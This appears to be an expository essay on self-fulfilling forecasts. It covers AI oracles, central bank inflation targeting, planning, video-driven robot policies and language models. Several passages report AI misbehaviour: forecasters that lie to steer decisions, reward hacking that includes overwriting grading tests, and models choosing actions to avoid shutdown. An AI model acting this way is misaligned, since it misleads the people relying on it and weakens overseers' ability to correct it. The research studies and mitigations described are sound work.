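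A predictor can also push the world towards a fixed point without searching for one. Demski describes a person who often asks the predictor what she will do and tends to follow the answer. Her behaviour becomes more regular, the predictor learns the new pattern, and its next predictions are even easier to follow. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell's follow-up, accepts that even a machine with only a vague picture of itself could make self-fulfilling prophecies if it believed that very accurate predictors exist.

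In the newspaper example, the outcome depends on how the AI arrives at its forecast. If engineers retrain the AI on what happened after each forecast, a forecast that starts below 60% will drift down to 10%, and one that starts above 60% will drift up to 90%. This process can end in a bank run, but it doesn't aim at one. An AI that searches for the forecast with the best score will announce that a bank run is certain, whatever forecast it starts from.

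Hudson lists four ways a predictor could still come to steer events. Its training might produce a system that searches for high-scoring predictions. Developers or markets might keep the systems that score best, which favors steering even if the training method doesn't. A system trained on past data might behave differently once it can influence events. And developers might build powerful systems by methods other than the gradual adjustment used now.

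### Predicting a world without the forecast

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed one remedy in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. A device hides the answer on randomly chosen occasions, and the system is scored only on those. It can't improve its score by influencing readers, because nobody has read an answer when it is scored.

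This requires occasions when the answer stays hidden and the outcome can still be observed, and the system must have no other way of affecting the event. Heitzig adds the more basic objection that someone who has read the answer is not in the world it describes. If a newspaper publishes a forecast that assumed no one would see it, it may mislead its readers about their own bank.

Whether this matters depends on the question. The intensive care staff need to know what will happen to a patient without extra care, and the hidden-answer forecast of 90% is the right one for that purpose. They can then act to make it false. A founder who wants to know her startup's chances after investors have read the forecast needs one that accounts for their reaction to it.

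### Leaving the effects out of training

A second remedy lets people read the forecast but doesn't reward the system for the forecast's effects. At each update, engineers move the forecast towards the true probabilities, ignoring how a different forecast would have changed the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to accurate forecasts, and that the fixed point the system reaches depends on where it started, not on which fixed point scores best.

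This works only if the updates converge, and in the intensive care unit they don't. When the system forecasts a 90% risk of death, the patients get extra care and 20% die, so it learns to forecast 20%. The next patients get no extra care and 90% die, so it goes back to forecasting 90%. A system that searched for the best score would settle on exactly 70%, just low enough to prevent the extra care, and 90% of the patients would die every time. The retrained system's forecasts fluctuate, but fewer patients die because every other group gets extra care.

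This method also doesn't determine which fixed point is desirable, so something else has to choose. Heitzig wants to take that choice away from the system by having it report a set of probabilities calculated by a fixed rule. In Heitzig's example, 10%, 80% and 90% are all accurate forecasts of a startup's success, and without any forecast its chance would be 40%. One rule gives the smallest set that passes Heitzig's consistency test, which contains 10% but neither 80% nor 90%, because reactions that start from 40% lower the probability. A second rule, which includes every accurate forecast, gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. The system's designers must still choose between the rules, and the wider range gives the founder very little information.

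### Competing forecasters

A third remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action and let people choose one. The intensive care unit could ask for the risk of death with and without extra care. If the actions are described in enough detail, the forecasts affect the outcome only through which action people choose.

A single forecaster still has a reason to lie, because it can affect which action people choose. If it honestly reports 20% with extra care and 90% without, the unit gives the care, and the forecaster scores 0.68 on average under the quadratic score. If it falsely reports 95% with extra care, the unit withholds the care, so the false forecast is never tested. The forecaster is then scored only on its accurate forecast of 90%, for an average of 0.82.

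Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose one forecaster tells the lie and the other is honest. For each action, the unit believes the more favourable forecast, so it gives the extra care, and 20% of the patients die. The honest forecaster scores 0.68 and the liar scores −0.45, so their rewards are about 1.13 and −1.13.

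The subtraction also removes the reward for making the world predictable. If the forecasters agree, choosing an outcome that is easier to predict raises all their scores equally, so none of them gains. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, people choose the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. An equilibrium here means that no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only those with this kind of competition can guarantee that people choose this action.

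The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. The basic version also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for actions that decision-makers don't take. If decision-makers sometimes choose at random among several acceptable actions, forecasters have a reason to be honest about all of those actions.

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. In the ordinary training, Hudson deliberately let the system learn from its influence on the decision. The system got better at predicting the outcome of whichever action was chosen, because it steered users towards actions with predictable outcomes, but its forecasts across all the actions got worse and the users' results stopped improving. With competing forecasts, both the forecasts across all actions and the users' results kept improving. In a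 second experiment, training on competing forecasts from two slightly different versions of the same system removed manipulation it had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive to manipulate.

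## When does it work to steer by a forecast?

Steering by a forecast works when the agent can recalculate the forecast for each action it considers. Central banks have the most developed version. Many of them have a goal for inflation, typically 2% a year, and pursue it by changing interest rates. A change in rates takes a year or two to affect prices, so a bank that waited until inflation missed the goal would always act too late. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, argues that the bank should instead set today's rate so that its own forecast of inflation equals the goal once the rate has had time to work.

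### Setting today's rate

Svensson derives this from a small model of the economy. Leaving out a third equation for outside influences, it is:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \alpha y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

$$y_{t+1} = \beta y_t - \gamma (i_t - \pi_t) + \eta_{t+1}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is inflation in year $t$, $y_t$ is the percentage by which output is above or below its normal level, and $i_t$ is the interest rate. The last term in each equation is a shock that nobody can foresee. High output this year raises inflation next year, and an interest rate above inflation lowers output next year. The rate therefore affects output after one year and inflation after two.

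Putting the second equation into the first gives the forecast of inflation two years ahead:

$$\pi_{t+2|t} = \pi_t + \alpha(1+\beta)\, y_t - \alpha\gamma\,(i_t - \pi_t)$$

The bank sets this equal to its goal, $\pi^*$, and solves for the rate:

$$i_t = \pi_t + \frac{\pi_t - \pi^* + \alpha(1+\beta)\, y_t}{\alpha\gamma}$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1. Inflation is 3%, output is 1% above normal and the goal is 2%. The bank expects inflation of 3.5% next year, and it is too late to change that. It can still affect the year after:

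| Interest rate | Forecast output next year | Forecast inflation in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% above normal | 3.75% |
| 5% | 1.5% below normal | 2.75% |
| 6.5% | 3% below normal | 2% |
| 8% | 4.5% below normal | 1.25% |

The bank chooses 6.5%. Inflation probably won't be exactly 2% in two years, because shocks will arrive after the decision.

This is ordinary planning, with the forecast as a quantity that the bank recalculates for each rate. The bank can work with a single number because of how its expected loss divides up. If it wants to keep the squared miss as small as possible on average, then

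$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi_{t+2} - \pi^*)^2\big] = (\pi_{t+2|t} - \pi^*)^2 + \text{variance of the shocks}$$

The rate affects only the first part, which is zero when the forecast equals the goal. If high rates also made inflation harder to predict, the bank would have to consider the variance too.

Target-seeking gives the same answer here. Svensson notes that a bank trying to maximise the chance that inflation lands in a symmetric band around the goal would choose the same interest rate, as long as shocks are equally likely to push inflation up or down. A bank that conditioned on 2% inflation would instead look up what it had done before the years in which inflation turned out to be 2%, including years when a lucky fall in oil prices brought inflation to that level.

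Although the bank acts on its forecast, it should still correct the forecast if new evidence contradicts it. If the forecast differs from the goal, the bank should change the rate. The television network that shaded its estimates of bank runs changed the published number instead.

A rate of 6.5% would cause a deep recession in this example. Svensson shows that a bank that also cares about output should close only part of the gap between forecast inflation and its goal each year, so the forecast it aims for depends on everything it values. If it gives a squared miss in output half the weight of a squared miss in inflation, and counts future years as much as the present one, it should halve the gap each year. Next year's forecast is 1.5 points above the goal, so the bank aims for 2.75% in the second year and sets the rate at 5%.

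Svensson would like the public to judge a central bank by its forecasts, since the bank can't prevent shocks that arrive after its decision. But a bank judged this way could keep the rate at 3% and publish a forecast of 2%. Until outsiders can verify the forecasts, Svensson prefers to base any penalties on actual inflation, as in New Zealand, where the bank's governor could lose the job.

### Other people's forecasts

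A bank could avoid this suspicion by using someone else's forecast. Robert Hall and Gregory Mankiw proposed in 1994 that central banks should steer by the consensus of outside forecasts of total spending in the economy. Outsiders may also know things that the bank doesn't.

The trouble is that a good outside forecast already allows for what the bank will do. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, gives a simple example. Measure inflation from the goal, so that zero is perfect. Inflation equals some underlying pressure $s$, plus the effect $u$ of the bank's policy, plus an unforeseeable shock. A private forecaster can see $s$. The bank can't, so it responds to the forecast $f$ with some strength $\lambda$:

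$$u = -\lambda f$$

The forecaster knows this, so an accurate forecast has to satisfy $f = s - \lambda f$, which gives

$$f = \frac{s}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose the pressure is 2 points. If the bank ignores the forecast, the forecaster reports 2. If the bank cuts inflation by exactly the amount forecast ($\lambda = 1$), the forecaster allows for the cut and reports 1, and inflation is 1 point too high on average. The bank then notices that forecasts are only half of the pressure, so it raises $\lambda$ to 2. The forecaster now reports 0.67, a third of the pressure, so the bank should raise $\lambda$ to 3, and so on. The bank always wants $\lambda$ to be $1 + \lambda$, which is impossible. The forecaster can give an accurate forecast (a fixed point) for any fixed response, but under no pair of rules are the forecaster and the bank both doing the best they can.

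If the bank succeeded completely, it would also lose the information it uses. Forecasters would always expect inflation to be on target, so their forecasts would be the same whether the pressure was high or low, and the bank couldn't tell how much to offset.

The bank can get close to its goal by reacting extremely strongly. With $\lambda = 99$, inflation is only 0.02 points too high on average. But if the forecaster reported 0.12 by mistake, the bank would push inflation almost 10 points below its goal. Woodford considers such a strong reaction unattractive because it gives the forecaster extreme power over the economy.

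A bank that could see the pressure directly would cancel it exactly, with $u = -s$. Only the shocks would then move inflation, so an analyst studying the records would find that the pressure didn't predict inflation, and might advise the bank to stop watching it. Woodford argues that a bank can't choose its indicators from past correlations alone, because it also needs to know how its own policy affects those correlations.

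Other signals can create a feedback loop when a central bank responds to them. Yields on short-term government debt have helped to predict inflation, so a bank might decide to raise its interest rate whenever they rise. But raising the rate raises those yields, so the bank would then have to raise it again.

Some rules instead allow several equilibria. In another of Woodford's models, the bank increases the money supply when short-term interest rates rise above longer-term ones, because such a rise can mean that people want to hold more money. But it can also mean that they expect a burst of inflation. If the bank responds strongly enough, it supplies the money that makes their expectation come true. In Woodford's numerical example, this danger begins at a response strength of 4. At 10, prices can rise simply because people expect them to.

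Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found the same two problems in a fuller model, with slowly adjusting prices and shocks to both supply and demand. Strict targeting of private forecasts typically had no equilibrium, and looser rules based on forecasts were especially prone to multiple equilibria. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

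A bank can still learn from outsiders if it asks them about economic *shocks*. Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, points out that Bernanke and Woodford allow the bank to put private forecasts of shocks into its own model. In the simple example, the forecaster would report the pressure of 2 points, and the bank would work out its response. Woolsey also objects that the argument assumes everyone shares one true model. Forecasters disagree and nobody knows the right model, so Woolsey would have the bank give some weight even to forecasts it thinks are wrong. That is a good reason to consult outsiders, but the bank still has to know what policy each of them is assuming.

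Before acting on a forecast, an agent needs to know who made it and what it assumes about the agent's own actions. The depot clerk's figure of 58% reflected the courier's habits. If the courier read it as her chance of arriving by noon on either route, she would be wrong about both.

### What a bank assumes about itself

A central bank that uses its own forecast still has to make assumptions about its later decisions. In Svensson's model, only today's interest rate affects inflation two years from now, but in more realistic models next year's rates matter too. Woodford (2007) compares the assumptions that banks have tried in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*.

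The Bank of England used to forecast inflation by assuming that its interest rate would stay constant. In February 2004 it forecast that, with a rate of 4%, inflation would reach 2% in two years and then keep rising. Anyone who believed this should have expected the bank to raise the rate within a year, so the forecast was evidence against its own assumption. Later that year the bank switched to assuming the path of rates that financial markets expected. This is more realistic, but if the forecast shows inflation missing the target on that one path, the bank still has to find a better one. The central banks of Norway and Sweden therefore began publishing forecasts of their own future rates and choosing among possible paths by their predicted results.

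The Bank of England has recently relied less on a single forecast. In a 2024 review of its methods, Ben Bernanke advised it to give less emphasis to the central forecast based on market rates and to add scenarios, according to investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake’s recommendations* (2024). The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) records that he also wanted staff to point out large forecasting errors, especially those that unexpected changes in the standard assumptions couldn't explain. This separates mistakes in the model from bad luck, which matters because the Bank uses the model to guide policy.

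The Bank of England's February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* still called the central projection a "reasonable baseline" and used scenarios to compare possible policy responses. In April, Reuters (2026) reported that the bank had moved away from a single forecast because of the Iran war and had published three scenarios. The bank said that its policy can't influence energy prices, and that the right policy would depend on how large and lasting the shock was. It held its rate at 3.75%.

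Its policymakers then described what they would do in different scenarios. investingLive (2026) reported in May that Swati Dhingra thought policy was already tight enough that the moderate scenario wouldn't require a rate rise. Sarah Breeden said that a long conflict in which higher energy costs spread to other prices and wages would require a quick and possibly forceful response. Both were still asking what a given rate would do, but they asked it separately for each scenario because the bank can't control which one occurs.

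By July, the Bank of England had gone back to a central projection, alongside two scenarios. LiveSquawk's *BoE holds rates as hawks gain another member* reports that the projection assumed interest rates would rise as markets expected, and showed inflation eventually falling below 2%. By Svensson's rule, that forecast was a reason to raise rates less than markets expected, though the bank's policymakers also had the two scenarios to consider.

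### Plans as forecasts

A person's plan also contains a forecast of what she will do. *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that in a poorly understood field, she should treat the plan only as a forecast and aim her efforts at something else.

Wentworth starts with a US high-school student who wants to be a doctor. The steps are well known: getting into college, studying the right sciences, getting into medical school and finishing the training. The student treats each step as a target, and this will probably work.

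By contrast, someone in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier from solid materials can safely predict little except that there will be surprises. Nobody has done it, and the existing theories don't work. Wentworth would look for *robust bottlenecks*, problems that stand in the way of many different approaches. Here that means finding ways to make prototypes quickly, even from strange materials, to see the electric fields and charges inside them, and to work out which conditions reproduce an odd result. Wentworth thinks this could have revealed the importance of very pure silicon and of small amounts of added impurities.

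The builder would still have a main plan, but it would describe the most likely path given the builder's own efforts. Even that path can be unlikely. If each of a plan's five steps has a 70% chance of going as expected, the chance that all five do is only 17%.

Expected values explain why the two cases differ. Suppose the builder can imagine three ways an amplifier might work, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. A month spent on a part that only the first design needs is worth 10 if that design is right and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 4 on average. A month spent on a measuring tool is worth 6 whichever design is right, so the builder should make the tool. If the first design had a 90% chance of being right, like the student's standard route into medicine, the specialised work would be worth 9 and the better choice.

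One commenter objects that Wentworth's title makes no sense in active inference, where a prediction and a way of changing the world are the same thing. The distinction is still useful because it affects what the builder does when an experiment rules out the expected design. A builder who treats the plan as a forecast revises it, while one who treats it as a target has a reason to keep trying to rescue the design.

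The commenter also says that bottlenecks are just subgoals, and that better advice would be to start with the subgoals that help on the most paths. This correction is fair, because Wentworth's builder still has targets, though they are now problems that many plans share instead of the steps of one plan. Another commenter suggests finding these shared problems by making many plans based on different models of what might happen, breaking the plans into steps, and looking for steps that recur.

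That procedure can only find obstacles shared by the plans someone has thought of. If those plans all rest on the same mistaken assumption, the real solution may avoid the obstacle they share. Wentworth's own evidence is a research programme in AI safety. Most of its priorities stayed the same after one unexpected change, when Wentworth switched its ultimate aim from giving AI systems human values to making them accept correction. Nobody yet knows whether those priorities were the right ones.

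Wentworth thinks the student should look for robust bottlenecks too, perhaps by choosing a more widely useful degree than a pre-medical one. The student might fail the entrance exam or come to dislike medicine. But Bratman valued intentions partly because they resist reconsideration, which lets other people rely on them. A plan the student is ready to change offers less of that benefit, a drawback Wentworth doesn't discuss.

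### Replanning at every step

*Model predictive control* is a standard engineering method for acting on a plan without being bound by it. A controller in a chemical plant, for example, uses a model to predict the results of possible sequences of actions over a limited period. It picks the best sequence, carries out only the first action, measures what happened, and plans again from there.

Central banks that publish a path for interest rates do much the same. According to Woodford, the Norwegian and Swedish banks describe their paths as forecasts, not commitments. They choose a new path at each round of decisions, and only the rate for the immediate future takes effect.

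The bank in the numerical example shows what replanning achieves. It sets the rate at 6.5%, expecting inflation of 3.5% next year and a rate cut to 2% then. Suppose a shock raises next year's inflation to 4% instead. If the bank still cuts the rate to 2%, inflation will be 2.75% two years after that decision. If it recalculates, it sets the rate at 3.5% and can expect inflation of 2% at that point. Neither rate can affect inflation one year after the decision, which the bank expects to be 2.5%.

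Replanning works less well when people react to the plan. Businesses set prices partly by what they expect the central bank to do, whereas the liquid in a chemical tank doesn't react to the controller's plan. Woodford imagines a bank that keeps policy loose now and always promises to bring inflation down in two years. Each time it replans, it postpones the deadline, so people have no reason to believe the promise. Even a bank with a perfect model and constant aims has this problem, because it benefits if people expect tight policy but would prefer looser policy once they have acted on that expectation.

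Woodford's solution is to choose a path on which inflation and output stay in a fixed balance at every future date, not just two years ahead. If nothing unexpected happens, a bank that applies the same test next year will have reason to stay on that path, so people can rely on its forecast even if it keeps replanning.

Replanning also can't fully replace Wentworth's bottlenecks. Basic model predictive control treats its model's predictions as certain and corrects the plan only after a prediction turns out wrong. The builder in 1940 has no reliable model to plan with, and needs experiments chosen for what they will teach. The student can replan every year, but if she gives up medicine after four years of a pre-medical degree, replanning won't recover those years.

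## How do machines behave when they are given a future to realise?

A robot given a generated video of the future usually carries out what the video shows, including its mistakes. Robots that search for a way to reach the state shown in a goal image don't copy such mistakes, but they struggle with long tasks. With language models, even a plain description of how AI systems behave can become partly true, because the model learns from it how an AI system acts.

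Suppose a robot arm at the courier's depot has to put a parcel on a shelf. A *video-first* robot generates a short video of an arm doing the job, then works out which movements would produce each frame. A *goal-image* planner starts with one picture of the parcel on the shelf and searches for movements that its world model predicts will lead there.

### From a video to movements

UniPi, an early video-first system, comes from *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023). It works in three steps:

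1. A video model takes the present camera image and a written instruction, and generates the frames that should follow.
2. A smaller model looks at each pair of neighbouring frames and estimates the action that leads from one to the other. Engineers call this *inverse dynamics*, because ordinary dynamics goes from an action to its result.
3. The robot carries out the actions in order.

To save computation, UniPi ran the whole sequence of actions in its experiments without observing the scene again. Decision Diffuser, a system from the same period, generated a sequence of states instead of images and, like UniPi, used inverse dynamics to find the actions.

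This design is attractive because the video model can learn from ordinary videos, which show what happens but not the motor commands a robot would need. Only the smaller model needs recordings of commands.

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, write the method as a product of two probabilities. Slightly simplified, it is:

$$P(\text{video, actions} \mid \text{past, instruction}) = P(\text{video} \mid \text{past, instruction}) \times P(\text{actions} \mid \text{past, video})$$

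The last factor is inverse dynamics, and it is a case of conditioning on an outcome. For a single step from state $s$ to the next state $s'$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a \mid s, s') = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)}{P(s' \mid s)}$$

This is the formula for the courier who conditioned on arriving by noon, with the next frame in place of $G$. The behaviour policy $\pi_0$ is whatever produced the robot recordings. If two movements would lead to the next frame equally often, the model assigns more probability to the one that is more common in those recordings. Inverse dynamics can recover the arm's movement from a video, but it can't reproduce luck, such as a parcel sliding off the gripper and landing neatly on the shelf.

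When the next frame is impossible, $P(s' \mid s)$ is zero and the formula is undefined, but a neural network will still produce an action.

The generated video is partly a forecast and partly a target. *EVO-WAM* (2026) describes it as showing "anticipated task behavior", which the robot's actions "are intended to realize".

### The leading systems

Most recent systems combine the video model and the inverse-dynamics model in one network, which engineers call a *world action model*. The survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) attributes this to two problems with keeping the models separate. Errors in the video pass into the actions uncorrected, and the video model gets no feedback on whether its videos led to good actions.

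DreamZero, built by Ye and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, is a network of this kind with 14 billion parameters. It predicts video and actions together, in batches of up to 1.6 seconds. After the robot has acted, the program replaces the predicted frames with real camera images before predicting again. The predicted video therefore guides the arm only briefly, and if events differ from it, the program works from what happened.

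DreamZero's baselines were vision-language-action models, which map an image and an instruction directly to an action without predicting the scene. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a newer world action model with one of the same baselines, π0.5, after training both on the same data. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports a third comparison. All the results below come from real robots.

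| System | Tasks | Result | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero (Ye and colleagues) | 10 familiar tasks, with new objects and places | 62.2% progress | 27.4% |
| DreamZero (Ye and colleagues) | 10 tasks absent from training | 39.5% progress | 16.3% |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 (Guo and colleagues) | 10 categories, no task-specific training | 58.5% success | 40.0% |
| *World Dreamer v5-lite* | 4 tasks | 78.8% success | 65.0% |

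Progress scores are higher than success rates because they give credit for partly finished tasks. When Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero on 20 unfamiliar tasks with a different arm, it scored 49% on progress but finished only 22.5% of its attempts. Success rates are also low on RoboDojo, a harder test that includes precise, long and memory-dependent tasks. The leading system in mid-September 2026 succeeded 23.6% of the time, according to *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), and Guo and colleagues reached 32.3% in October.

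Ye and colleagues traced most of DreamZero's failures to the video. In these cases, the video showed the wrong thing and the robot faithfully did it. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists this kind of faithfulness first among the qualities of a good inverse-dynamics model, meaning that the actions should reproduce the predicted change when the robot performs them.

Guo and colleagues therefore concentrated on the video. They trained a general-purpose video model on clips of whole tasks, with captions that specified the object, the hand or gripper, and the manner of moving. In 50 robot tests, a language model judged that the videos followed the instruction 4% of the time before this training and 90% of the time afterwards.

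Some world action models have no predicted future to realise when they act. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes systems that predict video only during training, as an extra task that improves what the network learns about movement. The robot then chooses its actions without generating a video.

### Searching for a goal image

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents a planner that takes an image as its goal. Its builders trained a network on 22 million videos and images to turn pictures into lists of numbers that summarise their content. They then trained a world model on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, including failed attempts, to predict how each action would change those numbers.

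To choose an action, the system does the following:

1. It converts the present camera image and the goal image into numbers.
2. It samples 800 possible actions and predicts the result of each.
3. It keeps the actions whose results come closest to the goal, samples new ones around them and repeats, for ten rounds in all.
4. The robot performs the resulting action, takes another picture and starts again.

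This is model predictive control, the method that chemical plants use. It is also very close to target-seeking. Writing $\hat{z}(s,a)$ for the predicted summary and $z_G$ for the summary of the goal image, the system's rule is

$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that minimises } \lVert \hat{z}(s,a) - z_G \rVert$$

with closeness to the picture in place of the probability of $G$. If a box blocks the shelf, the rule still picks the action whose result looks most like the picture, so the robot may end up holding the parcel against the box.

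The main comparison was with Octo, a model that also receives a goal image but learns by imitation. Its trainers took segments of old recordings, used a slightly later image from each recording as the goal, and trained the model to repeat the actions that had led there. Octo produces actions from the goal image, while V-JEPA 2 searches for actions that would reach the goal. Each figure below averages 20 attempts, ten in each of two laboratories that were new to both systems.

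| Task | V-JEPA 2 (search) | Octo (conditioning) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Octo learned from over a million robot recordings and V-JEPA 2 from 23,000, so a shortage of robot data doesn't explain Octo's results. But the two systems process images differently, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of searching versus conditioning.

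Performance depends on the quality of the world model as well as on the search. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action. When its builders ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a large video-generating model, each action took four minutes to choose. Pick-and-place attempts with Cosmos took over an hour each, and none succeeded.

V-JEPA 2 managed the pick-and-place tasks only because people gave it two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. The planner looks one action ahead, and if the goal is a parcel on a shelf, reaching for the parcel doesn't make the scene look much more like the goal. Looking further ahead would help, but the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, and prediction errors accumulate. A later system, CAPE, predicts all the future steps in parallel instead of one after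 another, according to the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026).

### When the future is unreachable

A generated video supplies the intermediate steps that a goal image lacks, but the robot may be unable to carry them out. In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026), Zhao, Ye and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained an inverse-dynamics model on 9,637 hours of robot recordings, froze it, and changed only the source of the images. The simulated test tasks were new to both the video models and the inverse-dynamics model.

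Replaying the recorded actions succeeded 72.3% of the time. Inferring the actions from the recorded images succeeded 57.0% of the time, so inverse dynamics lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points. With images from two leading video models, the success rate fell to 0.3–0.4%. Even with 50 tries per task, the robot succeeded at least once on only about 5% of tasks.

Many of the failed videos looked plausible. Their errors were mostly in the gripper and its contact with the object, which take up a small part of the picture. The video models used much of their capacity for the background instead. Zhao and colleagues changed the training so that a visual error counted more if it would change the inferred action. This raised the success rate with generated videos from near zero to 47.0%.

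These results seem to conflict with DreamZero's 39.5% progress on unfamiliar tasks, but the tests differed in many ways, including how they scored the robot. DreamZero also learns video and actions in the same network, so its actions can adapt to the kind of video it produces. It also updates from the real scene every second or two.

*StableIDM* (2026) improved the inverse dynamics. Working from generated videos, its robot grasped the object in 53.8% of attempts, compared with 42.3% for the best earlier method, though flaws in the videos still limited every method. *EVA* (2026) instead rewarded the video model for movements that a robot could execute, which raised success by 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points on three sets of simulated tasks.

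Published success rates can also hide failures caused by invalid videos. *PoseDiff* (2025) counts only the attempts that began with a valid video, because its purpose was to test the inverse dynamics. If half the videos are valid, and the robot succeeds on 80% of those and none of the others, the reported rate is 80% even though the robot completes only 40% of its tasks.

In *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026) tested the two designs on the same tasks. In one task, a simulated agent had to push a T-shaped block into position. The generated videos sometimes changed the block's shape or showed solid objects behaving impossibly. In the videos for another task, which involved walking around a wall, the agent could appear in two places at once.

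They also built a system that treats the video as a suggestion. It searches for states and actions together, subject to one strict condition: according to the world model, each state must follow from the previous state and action. Within that condition, it stays close to the video and tries to finish near the goal image. These are the success rates on the block task when the goal was 25 steps away:

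| Source of the video | Inverse dynamics | Video as a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| General video model | 0% | 56% |
| The same model after 100 demonstrations | 10% | 80% |
| An expert's recording | 52% | 98% |

Searching for a way to reach the goal image without a video succeeded 74% of the time. An unreliable video was therefore worse than none, even for a system that could depart from it. When Ziakas and colleagues made their system pass through the exact states in the video and search only for the actions, success with the adapted video model fell from about 80% to 12%.

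Good videos help most on long tasks. When the goal was 80 steps away, goal-image search succeeded 6% of the time, while the system that loosely followed an expert's video succeeded 36% of the time. Generated videos weren't good enough to help at this distance, where their best result was also 6%.

### Agents that forecast their own failures

Video-first robots try to make a prediction come true. In *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents*, Hübner, Burattini and colleagues (2025) instead built agents that predict their own behaviour in order to change it. The programmer explicitly represents the agents' beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) and, for each situation, lists actions in order of preference.

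In the main example, an agent has to cross a grid, and it takes whichever step brings it closest to its destination. This works until it meets a wall. It steps right, but the best next step is then to the left, so it goes back and forth for ever.

The improved agent runs its own program in a model of the grid before it moves. It always simulates its first preference, so it examines only one future. An ordinary planner with eight possible actions at each step could choose among over a billion ten-step sequences. The agent checks its simulated future for problems such as a missed deadline, a forbidden square or a square it has already visited.

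The simplest version gives up when it foresees a problem. Facing a single wall, it detected the loop after simulating ten states and never moved. A better version searches alternatives further down the programmer's list until it reaches a square from which its usual preferences lead to the goal. It crossed in 15 moves if it could depart from its preferences at the start. When it waited until it was near the wall, it needed 19, but it searched less than a third as many states and departed from its preferences less often.

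Like the intensive care unit's estimate of a patient's risk without extra care, this forecast is useful because the agent can make it false. It only helps if the agent gets it before committing to a course of action.

Looking ahead is harder when walls appear and disappear. In that case, the agent multiplies the probabilities of its predicted steps and stops simulating when the product falls below a threshold. If each step is 98% certain, the agent can look five steps ahead with a threshold of 0.9, or 59 steps ahead with a threshold of 0.3.

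With the threshold at 0.9 and a wall changing about once every ten moves, the agent crossed in time in only 30% of trials, because it spent too long searching for alternatives. It did better when the walls changed constantly, because it soon stopped looking ahead and moved at random whenever it had no good option. Hübner and colleagues recommend a threshold of about 0.3 for fairly stable surroundings and 0.9 for very changeable ones, though they tested this on only one kind of grid.

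### Descriptions that shape language models

Language models learn from a lot of text about AI systems, and developers then ask them to act as one, so a description of how AI systems behave can become a self-fulfilling forecast. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write a product review that gives a positive impression might hide the product's known faults.

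Hu and colleagues generated two large sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's language model. In one set, Claude often hacks its rewards, and in the other, it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking but contain no demonstrations of it. They trained several models on one set or the other, then gave the models tasks with an incentive to hack.

The largest model reward-hacked 4.7% of the time before this training. Training on documents about a reward-hacking Claude raised the rate to 9.1%, and training on documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. In a separate model, Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set of documents and fell to 2.9% with the second. Two of the smaller models each followed this pattern for only one of the two sets.

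Realistic further training removed most of the serious effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, but some milder effects remained. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues rewarded models for hacking after ordinary training had made reward-seeking very rare. The models that had read about a reward-hacking Claude became more reward-seeking than the others, so the documents may have had an influence that ordinary tests missed.

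In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch so they could control nearly all the training text about AI. Each version was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In two versions, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices, and the systems always behaved well in one version and always badly in the other.

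Tice and colleagues then asked each model to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. The bad action was always tempting, for example because it would help the assistant avoid being shut down. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one group of questions but not the other. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action:

| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
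|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

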